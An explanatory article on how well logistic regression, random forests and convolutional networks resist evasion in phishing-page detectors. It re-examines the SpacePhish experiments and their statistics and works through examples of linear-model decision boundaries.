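# Why Random Forests and Logistic Regression Sometimes Resist Evasion Better than Deep Networks on Web-Page Features

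## Web-page features, classifiers and evasion

Phishing is fraud in which a criminal puts up a web page that imitates a bank, a mail service or another trusted site and collects the passwords or card numbers that visitors enter. Browsers, mail filters and company networks try to recognise such pages before users reach them. Their oldest method is the blocklist, a list of addresses already reported as malicious. Blocklists raise few false alarms, but they lag behind new pages. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, cite a median campaign length of under 21 hours, with 95% of campaigns ending within 72 hours, so many pages steal data before any blocklist includes them.

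Many detectors therefore add a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort new pages into phishing and benign. Detectors of advertisements and trackers (scripts that follow users from site to site) often work the same way. But a phisher whose page is detected can change it and try again. How much worse the detector then performs depends partly on the kind of classifier it uses, and experiments have given conflicting results about which kind resists evasion best.

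### From a page to a verdict

*Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2022) describes the usual pipeline. The detector receives a page's address and its HTML, the markup from which a browser builds what the user sees. A feature extractor turns both into a row of numbers called features, such as the length of the address. The classifier computes a score from the features, and the detector compares that score with a cutoff to reach its verdict. The paper's own extractor produces 57 features. The first 35 concern the address and include facts that the extractor fetches from outside services, such as the age of the domain. The other 22 come from the HTML.

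The classifier receives only a page's row of feature values. Two pages with the same row therefore get the same verdict, however different they look to a person, and an edit that leaves the row unchanged has no effect on the verdict.

Most of these features are coarse. The extractor measures something, compares the result with fixed thresholds, and records +1 for a phishing-like value, 0 for a doubtful one and -1 for a benign-like one. (Some authors, Allagan and colleagues among them, use the opposite signs. Here +1 is always the phishing-like end.)

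The object ratio shows how this works. Phishing pages often borrow pictures and links from the site they imitate, so a large share of outside material is a warning sign. Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Raze to the Ground*, went through the 22 HTML features one by one and give this one as

object ratio = outside elements / (outside elements + the page's own elements),

where the elements are links, images and videos. A ratio under 0.15 becomes -1, a ratio over 0.30 becomes +1, and anything between becomes 0. Take a page with 20 such elements. If 9 come from outside, the ratio is 0.45 and the extractor records +1. With 5 it is 0.25, which gives 0, and with 2 it is 0.10, which gives -1. Anywhere from 20 outside elements down to 7 the recorded value stays at +1. Yuan and colleagues describe a simpler version of the feature, with a single cut at 0.15 and no doubtful band.

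Other features follow the same pattern with different cutoffs. The extractor records an address as benign-like below 53 characters and phishing-like above. It also calculates the share of a page's forms that look suspicious, for instance because they send their data to another site, and applies cutoffs at 0.5 and 0.75. A single hidden input field is enough for a value of +1. A few features are finer-grained. For example, the extractor scales a domain's page rank, a measure of the site's prominence, smoothly between -1 and +1.

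*Phishing Websites* (Mohammad and McCluskey, 2012), the best-known public collection in the field, also relies on thresholds like these. It describes 11,055 sites by 30 whole-number features each. If every feature could take three values, there would be about 206 trillion possible rows. For nearly all of them, a classifier has no example and must generalize from the rows it was trained on. Different classifiers generalize differently, which is one reason to expect them to respond differently to an edited page.

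A small invented page will serve for worked examples. It has five features.

| Feature | What the extractor finds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: address length | a long address | +1 |
| B: outside objects | a large share from other sites | +1 |
| C: form | sends data elsewhere | +1 |
| D: hidden inputs | none | -1 |
| E: domain age | a young domain | +1 |

The page's row is (+1, +1, +1, -1, +1), and a sensible detector should flag it. Some features are harder for the page's owner to change than others. Allagan and colleagues estimate that editing the address or the HTML takes at most a day, while acquiring a respectable domain age takes weeks or months, longer than most campaigns last.

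### What the classifiers compute

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total q into a number between 0 and 1:

q = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and score = 1 / (1 + e^(-q)).

Training sets the weights. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, the usual cutoff, and larger totals bring the score closer to 1. If all five weights for the invented page were 1 and the constant were 0, the total would be 3 and the score about 0.95. A given change in one feature moves the total by the same amount, whatever the other features are.

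A random forest consists of decision trees. Each tree applies a chain of tests on single features, such as whether B is above 0 and, if so, whether E is above 0. Each chain ends in a leaf, which assigns the class that was more common among the training pages that reached it. A single tree's predictions are erratic, so the method, which Breiman introduced in *Random Forests* (2001), trains many trees and predicts the class that gets the most votes. Randomness in the training makes the trees differ. For example, the training program may have to choose each test from a few randomly selected features. According to the analysis in *Random Forests*, the forest's error depends on how accurate the individual trees are and how correlated their mistakes are. The forests that Allagan and colleagues attacked had 100 trees, each at most ten tests deep. If 70 of 100 trees vote for phishing, the score is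 0.7, though many programs average the trees' probabilities instead of counting votes. In a related method, boosted trees, the training program adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the sum so far. The term "tree ensemble" covers both random forests and boosted trees.

A convolutional network first slides filters, which are short lists of weights, along the input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds the products. On the invented page, a filter of width three with weights (1, 1, 1) covers A, B and C, then B, C and D, then C, D and E, and gives 3, 1 and 1. A pooling step keeps the largest result, here 3. The outputs of many filters then pass through fully connected layers, where each unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The network learns all these weights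 together. Opara, Chen and Wei (2020) built such a network to detect phishing in *Look Before You Leap*. Its last layer uses the score formula given above, so the end of the network is in effect a logistic regression on quantities the earlier layers compute.

Their network takes raw text, 180 characters of the address and 2,000 of the HTML, and its filters each span eight characters. Filters suit this input because neighbouring characters form words and tags. Yuan and colleagues instead gave their convolutional network the same row of features that they gave to logistic regression and the random forest. Features in that row are neighbours only because someone listed them in that order, so it is less obvious what a sliding filter gains.

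Logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees are called shallow models because they lack the several stacked learned layers of a deep network. The shallow models have similar accuracy on unaltered pages. *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment* (2026) reports accuracies of 91.96% for logistic regression, 94.87% for a random forest and 95.21% for a form of boosted trees on Mohammad and McCluskey's collection. Some newer detectors do not use a row of features. For example, *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) tests language models that take the HTML itself as text.

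### Evasion

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, separates attacks during training, in which the attacker corrupts the examples or the model, from attacks on a finished model. Evasion is an attack on a finished model in which the attacker alters a malicious input so that the classifier labels it benign. For phishing, the altered page must also fool a person and deliver the password to the attacker.

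Experimenters can edit the real page or its address and run the extractor on the result, or they can make a feature edit, which overwrites numbers in the row directly. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why the difference matters. The extractor turns pages into rows, but there is generally no way to work back from a row to a page. An attacker who has found a row that would pass still has to find a page that produces it, and there may be none. For example, two of the HTML features that Montaruli and colleagues describe count the same elements. The object ratio discussed above is -1 only when less than 15% of those elements come from outside, while the other feature is +1 when outside elements outnumber the page's own. No page can have both values, but a careless feature edit can produce a row that does.

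Page edits also have side effects. Suppose the owner of the invented page moves it to a shorter address to bring A down to -1. The extractor identifies "outside" links by comparing each link with the page's own address, so files that used to count as the page's own may now count as foreign, which can push B the wrong way. A feature edit to A changes only A, so tests built on feature edits can overstate what a phisher can do.

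Yuan and colleagues defend feature edits on the ground that an attacker who has broken into the detector, say on a victim's computer, can set the feature values directly, without a matching page. That is true, but they acknowledge that this attack takes much more effort, and few phishers would bother. Feature edits are better treated as a bad case for the defender, unless the experimenter has checked that real pages could produce the edited values.

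What the attacker knows matters as much as where they edit the page. In a blind attack, the attacker prepares the page without seeing any output from the detector. Yuan and colleagues assume a phisher who has guessed a couple of the features from published research and can't check whether an edit helped. Sometimes the edit makes the page look more suspicious. In a query attack, the attacker submits altered pages and uses the detector's responses to choose the next change. Montaruli and colleagues let their attacker see the detector's score after each attempt and allow about 30 attempts per page; a harder variant reveals only the verdict. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, finds an alteration that fools it, and tries that alteration on the real detector. This can succeed because, as NIST notes, separately trained models often have similar boundaries between the classes.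 The literature tends to call all three "black-box" attacks, which obscures the large difference between guessing once and using feedback to revise a guess 30 times.

Some evidence of what real phishers do comes from a study, described by NIST, of a commercial detector that judged pages by their appearance. Among 4,600 pages on which the detector was unsure, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to evade it, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. This is a reason to study crude, unguided edits, but it cannot show how common cleverer attacks are, because the sample leaves out any page that passed with full confidence.

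### Measuring the loss

The detection rate is the share of malicious pages that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign pages that it flags by mistake. Neither rate means much without the other. A detector that flagged every page would have a perfect detection rate that no attack could lower, but it would be useless. Even a small false positive rate is a problem because benign pages far outnumber malicious ones. With 10,000 benign pages and 100 phishing pages, a false positive rate of 1% produces 100 false alarms, as many as there are phishing pages to catch. Lowering a detector's cutoff can also make it seem more robust, but it increases false positives.

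The size of a drop in detection rate needs the same care. Suppose one model flags 98 of 100 phishing pages before an attack and 88 after it, while another flags 60 before and 57 after. The second model loses only 3 points, compared with 10 for the first, but it now misses 43 phishing pages while the first misses 12. The comparison is also unfair because the second model could not lose the 40 pages it had already missed, and the 60 it caught may have been the most blatant ones.

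Experimenters deal with this by fixing the set of pages in advance. Yuan and colleagues took 100 phishing pages that their best detector had caught and altered the same 100 for every model, so a weaker model can miss some before any are altered. Allagan and colleagues drew 300 pages that all four of their models had caught, so every model starts at 100% detection. The second design better isolates the effect of the attack, but it is a poorer guide to how a weak detector would perform in use, where the unaltered pages it misses also count.

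The comparison between shallow and deep models goes back to *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022), which found that some detectors were immune to the easiest page edits. In the extended version, Yuan and colleagues contrast a random forest whose detection rate did not measurably fall with a convolutional network whose rate did. Both models faced a blind attacker, and a model that keeps its detection rate against guesses may not keep it against an attacker who can search for edits that work.

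## Eighteen phishing detectors under cheap page edits

Apruzzese and colleagues built 18 phishing detectors and attacked each in 12 ways. They took the contrast between the random forest and the convolutional network as a sign that shallow models can be more resilient than deep ones. The study is unusually careful for its field. The researchers trained each detector 50 times on different random selections of pages, 900 models in all, and released their code. According to the project's website, *SpacePhish Description and Resources* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022), outside reviewers replicated the results.

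The complete figures in the extended version by Yuan and colleagues make the original comparison look much weaker, but they also include some better evidence for the random forest.

### The detectors

The pages came from two collections. The first, DeltaPhish, has 1,012 phishing pages and 5,511 benign ones. Its creators assembled it to study phishing on legitimate websites that criminals have broken into. The second, which the researchers call Zenodo, is a random sample of 2,000 phishing and 2,000 benign pages from a collection of about 100,000 phishing and 4 million benign pages. Both include each page's address and original HTML, so the researchers could edit a page and run the feature extractor again.

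On each collection, the researchers trained logistic regression, a random forest and a convolutional network. They chose logistic regression because Google Chrome's phishing filter was thought to use it, and the forest because it often performs best in comparisons of phishing detectors. They trained three versions of each algorithm, using the 35 address features, the 22 HTML features or all 57. The smaller sets are useful because a mail filter may have only a link to check, and a defender may deliberately drop features that attackers can change easily.

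In every run, a random 80% of the pages served for training and the other 20% for testing. These are the average results on unaltered test pages, with the false positive rate in brackets:

| Model | Features | Zenodo | DeltaPhish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | address | 0.95 (3.7%) | 0.24 (1.1%) |
| Logistic regression | HTML | 0.82 (14.4%) | 0.74 (1.8%) |
| Logistic regression | all | 0.96 (2.5%) | 0.81 (1.3%) |
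| Random forest | address | 0.98 (0.7%) | 0.45 (0.3%) |
| Random forest | HTML | 0.93 (2.5%) | 0.94 (0.6%) |
| Random forest | all | 0.98 (0.7%) | 0.97 (0.1%) |
| Convolutional network | address | 0.96 (2.1%) | 0.55 (3.7%) |
| Convolutional network | HTML | 0.88 (15.5%) | 0.81 (0.8%) |
| Convolutional network | all | 0.97 (1.8%) | 0.93 (0.5%) |

The forest had the lowest false positive rate in all six settings and the highest detection rate in five. In the Zenodo collection, detection depends almost entirely on the address features. In DeltaPhish these features are weak, probably because a page on a hacked site has the address of a real organisation, and the HTML features matter much more. An attack on the same features can therefore be harmless on one collection and severely reduce detection on the other, whatever the classifier.

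### Twelve blind attacks

On each collection, the researchers made 12 altered versions of the 100 phishing pages that their best detector had caught. These versions come from four families of attack, each with an address version, an HTML version and a combined version. The blind attacker has guessed two features, the length of the address and the object ratio.

*Cheap page edits* need a few lines of code and a rough idea of how detectors work. The address version replaces the page's address with a short one from a link-shortening service. The HTML version is meant to lower the object ratio. On DeltaPhish it pads the page with invisible links to the page's own site, and on Zenodo it rewrites the existing links in a form that the extractor does not count.

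*Informed page edits* are similar, but the attacker knows the extractor's cutoffs and changes the page just enough to get under them. This knowledge makes no difference for the address, because a shortened address is already far below the 53-character cutoff.

*Consistent feature edits* happen inside the detector. The researchers worked out what a page edit ought to do to the row of numbers and wrote those values in directly. For the address version they set 20 features to -1, but they also set 11 to +1, because a page that moves to a new address has side effects that look suspicious. (They list exactly the same values for the combined version. The forest's results against the two versions are very different, so at least one of the lists must be wrong.)

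*Free feature edits* also happen inside the detector, whether or not a real page could have the resulting values. The address version sets 27 of the 35 address features to -1, the HTML version sets 20 of the 22 HTML features to -1, and the combined version sets all 47. The attacker still does not know which features the model relies on.

The next table gives the average detection rates on the 100 pages for the detectors that use all 57 features. LR stands for logistic regression, RF for random forest and CN for convolutional network.

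| Attack | Zenodo LR | Zenodo RF | Zenodo CN | DeltaPhish LR | DeltaPhish RF | DeltaPhish CN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cheap, address | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Cheap, HTML | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Cheap, both | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Informed, address | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
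| Informed, HTML | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Informed, both | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Consistent, address | 0.46 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Consistent, HTML | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Consistent, both | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Free, address | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Free, HTML | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
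| Free, both | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

### The finding behind the claim

The claim about shallow models comes from the combined cheap edit on Zenodo. In the charts, the forest and the network both seemed to lose very little, so Apruzzese and colleagues used Welch's t-test to compare each model's 50 detection rates before the edit with its 50 rates after it. The test checks whether two averages differ by more than the scatter between runs would explain. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the edit had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.221 for the forest and 0.002 for the network. They concluded that the edit affected the network but not the forest.

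They claimed only that shallow methods "can be" more resilient than deep ones "against our proposed attacks". They did not expect every phishing detector to respond as theirs had.

### Results that point the other way

Logistic regression is also a shallow model, but it did far worse than either of the others. Under the combined edit, it fell from 0.86 to 0.36 on DeltaPhish and from 0.98 to 0.32 on Zenodo. On Zenodo, the address edit alone lowered it only to 0.82, and the HTML edit alone to 0.95. One edit can move a page's score much closer to the cutoff without crossing it, and a second can then push it across. Since one shallow model ranked highest and another lowest, shallowness can hardly explain the ranking.

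The forest did not always beat the network, either. On DeltaPhish, the combined edit lowered the forest from 0.95 to 0.77 and the network from 0.95 to 0.84. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that the network appeared slightly more robust, though it was the weaker detector on unaltered pages.

The gap was much larger when the researchers changed feature values inside the detector on Zenodo. The network caught 99% of the pages under the combined consistent edit, while the forest caught 21%. The network caught 51% under the free address edit, and the forest 7%. The researchers found this surprising and suggested it might justify using a deep network on Zenodo. Such attacks are weak evidence about everyday evasion, but they show that the forest was not generally robust.

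The result on DeltaPhish is equally lopsided in the forest's favour. Against the free address edit, the forest still caught 88% of the pages, while the network caught 4%. The forest probably made little use of the address features, since it caught almost as many phishing pages with HTML features alone as with all 57 features. The researchers give a similar explanation for Zenodo, where overwriting nearly all the HTML features barely reduced detection by either model. In both cases, the detection rate seems to depend on whether the attacker happened to change the features that the model uses.

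The forest and the network started at the same rate on both sets of 100 pages, so their final rates are directly comparable. In the 12 tests with page edits, the forest ended higher in 8, the network in 3, and they tied in 1. Several of those gaps were only a point or two. In the 12 tests with feature edits, the network ended higher in 6 and the forest in 4, with 2 ties. The forest therefore had a modest tendency to do better against page edits, but on DeltaPhish alone each model ended higher in three of those tests.

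### Edits that miss or backfire

A blind edit can easily leave a feature's value unchanged, since the attacker may shorten an address that was already short or add links without moving the object ratio past a cutoff. Only 1,500 of the 4,000 addresses in Zenodo and 1,909 of the 6,523 in DeltaPhish were longer than 54 characters, so the length feature already had its benign value for most pages. The researchers do not give separate counts for phishing pages.

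Some edits made pages easier to catch. When the researchers gave the DeltaPhish pages shortened addresses, detection rose from 0.56 to 0.84 for the forest that used only address features and from 0.65 to 0.91 for the corresponding network. On Zenodo, it rose to 1.00 for all three address-only models. The extractor has a separate feature for well-known shortening services, so the edit that changes the length feature to -1 also changes this one to +1. The page also loses any advantages of its old address, which may be considerable on a hacked site. Yuan and colleagues' general explanation is that the attacker is guessing, and a guess can bring a page closer to what the model has learned to regard as phishing.

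Results varied widely between runs. Over the 50 runs on DeltaPhish, the address-only forest's average of 0.84 has a standard deviation of 0.33, and the network's 0.91 has one of 0.28. The likely reason is that the extractor computes the address features from the shortened link itself, without following it to its destination, so all 100 pages end up with the same domain, much the same length and the same shortening flag. The pages are therefore almost identical to an address-only model, which flags nearly all of them or nearly none. If every run had been strictly all or nothing, an average of 0.91 would have had a standard deviation of 0.29, very close to the observed 0.28.

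On DeltaPhish, the combined edits did less damage in their informed version than in their cheap one, although Yuan and colleagues expected the opposite and describe their results as confirming that expectation. The forest caught 77% of the pages after the cheap edits and 92% after the informed ones. Detection rose from 84% to 87% for the network and from 36% to 63% for logistic regression. Perhaps the cheap edit added links without limit and so also changed other features that count links, while an attacker who stops at the cutoff for the object ratio would leave those features alone.

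The researchers also tried the low-effort HTML edit on eight detectors from a public evasion contest, using the contest's 10 phishing pages. The detectors' average confidence that the pages were phishing fell by 3.4%. For two of the detectors, the average drop was 17.5%, and one page fell from 0.90 to 0.43 on both, which is low enough to pass. The contest's organisers did not reveal the model types, so this test cannot be used to compare forests with networks. It does show that a blind edit usually fails but occasionally works on detectors that the researchers had not built.

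### What the two p-values can show

The forest and the network both fell from 0.97 to 0.94 on average, so their different p-values (0.221 for the forest and 0.002 for the network) do not mean that the network had the larger average drop.

The p-values differ because the scatter differs. Welch's test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

t = (average before - average after) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 50),

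where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after the edit. Before it, both models had a standard deviation of 0.009. Afterwards the network had 0.063 and the forest 0.171. That gives

- forest: t = 0.03 / 0.024 = 1.2, so p = 0.22
- network: t = 0.03 / 0.009 = 3.3, so p = 0.002

which are the published p-values. The network's result is significant because its 50 versions responded fairly consistently. The forest's is not significant because its versions responded so inconsistently that the test could not pin down the average.

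An average detection rate of 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.171 is a strange basis for calling the forest immune. Detection rates cannot exceed 1, so a spread that wide around 0.94 requires some very low rates. The variance can be at most (highest possible value - average) × (average - lowest value). Here 0.171² is about 0.029, and 0.029 / 0.06 is about 0.49, so the lowest rate can be no more than about 0.45. Even allowing for rounding, at least one of the 50 forests must have missed more than half of the altered pages. A similar spread would result if 44 forests caught every page and the other 6 caught half, which gives an average of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.16. A defender who trains and installs a single forest might get one of the bad ones.

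Confidence intervals, which show the range of average effects compatible with the data, lead to the same conclusion. The approximate 95% interval runs from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 8 for the forest, and from a loss of 1 point to a loss of 5 for the network. The forest's interval includes zero, but it also includes losses larger than any in the network's. The forest's non-significant result therefore leaves open whether it lost anything, and it may well have lost more than the network did.

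Another row of the table gives stronger evidence that the forest was not immune on Zenodo. When the researchers edited only the HTML, the forest's detection also fell from 0.97 to 0.94, but with a standard deviation of just 0.012. The same test gives t = 14, which is highly significant. Adding the address edit left the average loss at three points but made the results so variable that the loss was no longer significant.

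The two p-values would not have compared the models even if they had reflected falls of different sizes, because each one compares a single model's performance before and after the edits. Suppose one model loses 3 points with a margin of error of 2.9 and another loses 3 points with a margin of 3.1. Only the first result is significant, but nothing suggests that the models differ. To claim that the forest is more resilient than the network, one has to test the difference between their losses.

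### How far the measurements can be trusted

A three-point fall is small, and the experiment contains two accidental checks on how much the figures move for no good reason.

An edit to a page's HTML cannot change its address, so the detection rate of the network that used only address features should have stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues write that it did, but in their full table this network's rate on Zenodo fell from 0.96 to 0.93 after the cheap HTML edit and to 0.95 after each of the other HTML edits. Some outside lookup, such as a domain's page rank, may have returned a different result the second time, or the table may contain a mistake. The network's standard deviations on unaltered pages are identical to the forest's for all three feature sets on Zenodo, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Whatever the cause, a spurious change of three points is as large as the drop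 that the claim about the network depends on.

The address edits provide the other check, because the cheap and informed versions are the same edit with different random characters in the short address. The forest and the network scored within a point of their first results the second time. Logistic regression on DeltaPhish scored 0.47 the first time and 0.73 the second. Its weakness is real, since it lost heavily in many tests, but its exact score on any one attack deserves little weight.

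Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that the 50 runs used different malicious pages for the attacks, but in the journal version, Yuan and colleagues describe one set of 100 pages, chosen in the first run. The published results fit the second account. Logistic regression on Zenodo's HTML features caught 80% of the unaltered pages, with a standard deviation of 0.013 across runs. A new random set of 100 pages in each run would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.04 by chance alone. The runs therefore show how much the results vary with retraining, but not how much they would vary with other phishing pages. A p-value of 0.002 means that the average network would probably lose some detection on these 100 pages. It is much weaker evidence about phishing pages in general, especially when the edit makes the pages so similar.

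The researchers also do not report whether they kept the 100 pages out of the training data in the other 49 runs. If they drew a fresh random split for each run, about 80 of the 100 would have been in the training data each time, and a forest can nearly memorise its training pages. The figures show no sign of this. On DeltaPhish, the forest caught 95% of the 100 pages before any edit, slightly less than its 97% on unseen test pages. Comparing a forest with a network still requires knowing whether the pages were kept out.

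### A head start for the forest

The choice of pages also complicates the comparison. The researchers used only phishing pages that the best detector had caught, and on both collections that detector was a random forest. The sample therefore excluded any page that a network would have caught but the forest missed. This gave the forests no visible advantage at the start, because forest and network both began at 0.97 on Zenodo and 0.95 on DeltaPhish. But the pages still suited a forest, and choosing them with the network might have produced different results.

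The forest was also the better detector on unaltered pages, and that alone could make it harder to evade. If two models flag a page with scores of 0.95 and 0.55, and the cutoff is 0.5, an edit that lowers both scores by 0.1 gets the page past only the second model. A model of any type that separates the two classes better tends to score more pages far from the cutoff. The forest's resistance may therefore come from fitting these particular data well rather than from being a forest. The network may also have been a poor representative of deep learning, since its filters slid over features in an arbitrary order.

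This problem remains even when the models start at the same detection rate, because their false positive rates differed. With all features on Zenodo, the forest wrongly flagged 0.7% of benign pages and the network 1.8%. On DeltaPhish the rates were 0.1% and 0.5%. Raising the network's cutoff to match the forest's false positive rate would make it catch fewer phishing pages both before and after an edit. The network's lead over the forest on DeltaPhish, 0.84 against 0.77, came with about five times the false positive rate, and it might shrink or disappear if the rates were equal.

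### The comparison that was missing

A direct test would have used the design that the researchers already had. In each run i, both models learn from the same training pages and face the same altered pages. One can therefore calculate

Dᵢ = (forest before - forest after) - (network before - network after),

the forest's loss minus the network's loss. If the 50 values of D average below zero, and the confidence interval excludes zero, the forest lost less. Taking the difference within each run also removes much of the noise that comes from an easy or difficult training set.

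The published tables don't include individual runs, but the averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough version of this test. It treats the models' results as independent, and rounding could shift each figure by a point or two.

| Page edit, all features | Forest's loss minus network's loss | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zenodo, cheap, both | 0 points | -5 to +5 |
| Zenodo, cheap, address | -6 points | -8 to -4 |
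| Zenodo, informed, both | -11 points | -17 to -5 |
| DeltaPhish, cheap, both | +7 points | +4 to +10 |

The test behind the claim shows no clear difference between the models, but the result is too uncertain to call them equal. The forest has a real lead in two other tests on Zenodo, which the original discussion hardly mentions. On DeltaPhish, the network has a real lead against the combined cheap edit. All these intervals cover only variation from retraining and apply only to the 100 chosen pages.

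The detectors that used only HTML features offer stronger support for the forest. Adding invisible links to the page's own site lowered the network from 0.79 to 0.35 on DeltaPhish and the forest from 0.95 to 0.84. Yuan and colleagues later tried the same edit on Zenodo, where the network fell from 0.86 to 0.61 and the forest rose from 0.90 to 0.94. The forest did better on both collections, and the gaps are far too large for rounding or retraining to explain. But the HTML-only network was a much worse detector to begin with. On Zenodo it wrongly flagged 15.5% of benign pages, compared with 2.5% for the forest. And on DeltaPhish the order reversed when the attacker knew the cutoff and added only as many links as necessary. The network then rose to 0.86, and the forest fell to 0.80.

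To test whether the type of model explains the difference, an experimenter would have to control for clean accuracy. One way is to set every model's cutoff so that it flags the same share of benign pages, then draw new phishing pages for each run from pages that no model has trained on. Another is to weaken a forest, using fewer or shallower trees, until it is no better than the network on unaltered pages. If that forest still lost less under attack, its structure would be a plausible reason. To claim immunity, the experimenter would also have to decide in advance what loss is too small to matter, say one percentage point, and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. On Zenodo, the forest's interval for the combined cheap edit extends to a loss of 8 points, even against an attacker who only guessed. The extended version also includes stronger page edits, and other researchers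 have let the attacker query the detector.

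## Linear models: how much one edit can change

Logistic regression did worst in most of Yuan and colleagues' tests, and its formula is simple enough that we can see why. For any page, we can calculate the smallest change that gets it past a linear model. That change depends on how the model's weights are distributed across the features and which features a phisher can change.

### The distance to the boundary

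At the usual cutoff, logistic regression flags a page when its total, q, is above 0. The boundary between the classes is where q is 0, so an attacker has to lower a flagged page's total by q to reach it.

Suppose the attacker pays for the amount of change, added up over all features. Changing feature i by one unit moves the total by |wᵢ|, the size of its weight. No unit of change can lower the total by more than the largest weight, so the attacker has to pay at least

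q / (largest |wᵢ|).

Putting the whole change into the feature with the largest weight costs exactly this much, so this is the minimum.

Other ways of charging the attacker lead to a formula of the same shape:

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

Here q is w·x + b, and ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm, in effect, as the most that an edit of size 1 can change q. If the size of an edit is its straight-line distance, the dual norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the size is the largest change to any single feature, so that the attacker can change every other feature by the same amount without making the edit larger, the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the nearest boundary point for this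 whole family of size measures, a result it credits to Melachrinoudis.

Doubling all the weights and the constant doubles both q and the dual norm, so the distance stays the same. But a page that scored 0.95 would now score 0.997, so a high score alone does not mean that a page is hard to disguise.

### The invented page under two models

The invented page from the first section has the row (+1, +1, +1, -1, +1). Two models each have a constant of 0 and weights that sum to 4. The uneven model has weights (0.5, 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so half its weight is on B, the share of outside objects. The even model has a weight of 0.8 on every feature. "Clearing" a feature means changing it from +1 to -1, which lowers a model's total by twice that feature's weight.

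| Edit | Uneven: total | Uneven: score | Even: total | Even: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| Clear B | -1.0 | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Clear A | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Clear A and C | 1.0 | 0.73 | -0.8 | 0.31 |

The uneven model is more confident about the unedited page, but one edit defeats it. The even model still flags the page after any single edit, so the attacker needs two. By the formula, the distance is 3.0 / 2 = 1.5 units for the uneven model and 2.4 / 0.8 = 3.0 units for the even one. Clearing a feature changes it by two units, so these distances equal 0.75 and 1.5 cleared features, which round up to one edit and two.

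This ranking depends on how the attacker's changes are measured. In straight-line distance, the page is 1.34 from both models' decision boundaries. If all the features shift by the same amount, the uneven model is slightly harder to evade, requiring a shift of 0.75 in each feature against 0.60 for the even model. Even weights are a defence against an attacker who makes a few large changes, which describes phishers who edit one or two features of a page fairly well.

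The formula also allows values that no extractor would record, such as 0.3 or anything below -1. On coarse features, it therefore gives only a lower limit on how much an attacker must actually change. For instance, lowering B to the doubtful value of 0 leaves the uneven model's total at 1.0, and the model still catches the page.

Some features also take more effort to change than others. If a unit of change in feature i takes effort cᵢ, the attacker looks for the feature with the largest |wᵢ| / cᵢ, which moves the total most per unit of effort. Suppose the weight of 2 were on E, the domain's age, and B had 0.5 like the rest. Clearing A, B and C together would then lower the total from 3 to 0, which is exactly on the cutoff, and a phisher who cannot wait for the domain to age would have nothing left to clear. A model with very uneven weights can therefore resist well, provided that the heavily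 weighted features are hard to change.

### When the attacker does not know the weights

All this assumes an attacker who picks the best feature. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved that for a linear classifier with n features, random noise typically has to be about √n times as large as the best-chosen change, in straight-line distance, to have a fair chance of changing the classification. With 57 features, that is about 7.5 times as large, up to a constant factor.

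A phisher who can't see the model can still guess that a long address looks suspicious, but doesn't know how much weight each feature carries. If the phisher clears two of the invented page's four suspicious features at random, the uneven model misses the page half the time, because three of the six possible pairs include B. The even model misses it every time, since clearing any two features is enough. Even weights help against an attacker who knows the model, but they can hurt against one who makes several edits blindly.

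### DeltaPhish

DeltaPhish, the name of one of Yuan and colleagues' collections, is also the name of a detector. Corona, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *DeltaPhish*, assembled the collection to test it. A phishing page on a hacked website imitates a bank or a shop, so it usually looks unlike the rest of the site, and the detector compares it with the site's home page. (The collection has 4,499 legitimate pages. The 5,511 that Yuan and colleagues count as benign is the total with the phishing pages included.)

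Eleven HTML features measure how similar the two pages are. Most divide the number of items the pages share, such as links or title words, by the number of distinct items across both pages. A linear support vector machine combines the features into a weighted total, as logistic regression does, but its training favours weights that leave a wide gap between the classes. It caught more than 97% of unaltered phishing pages and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of legitimate ones.

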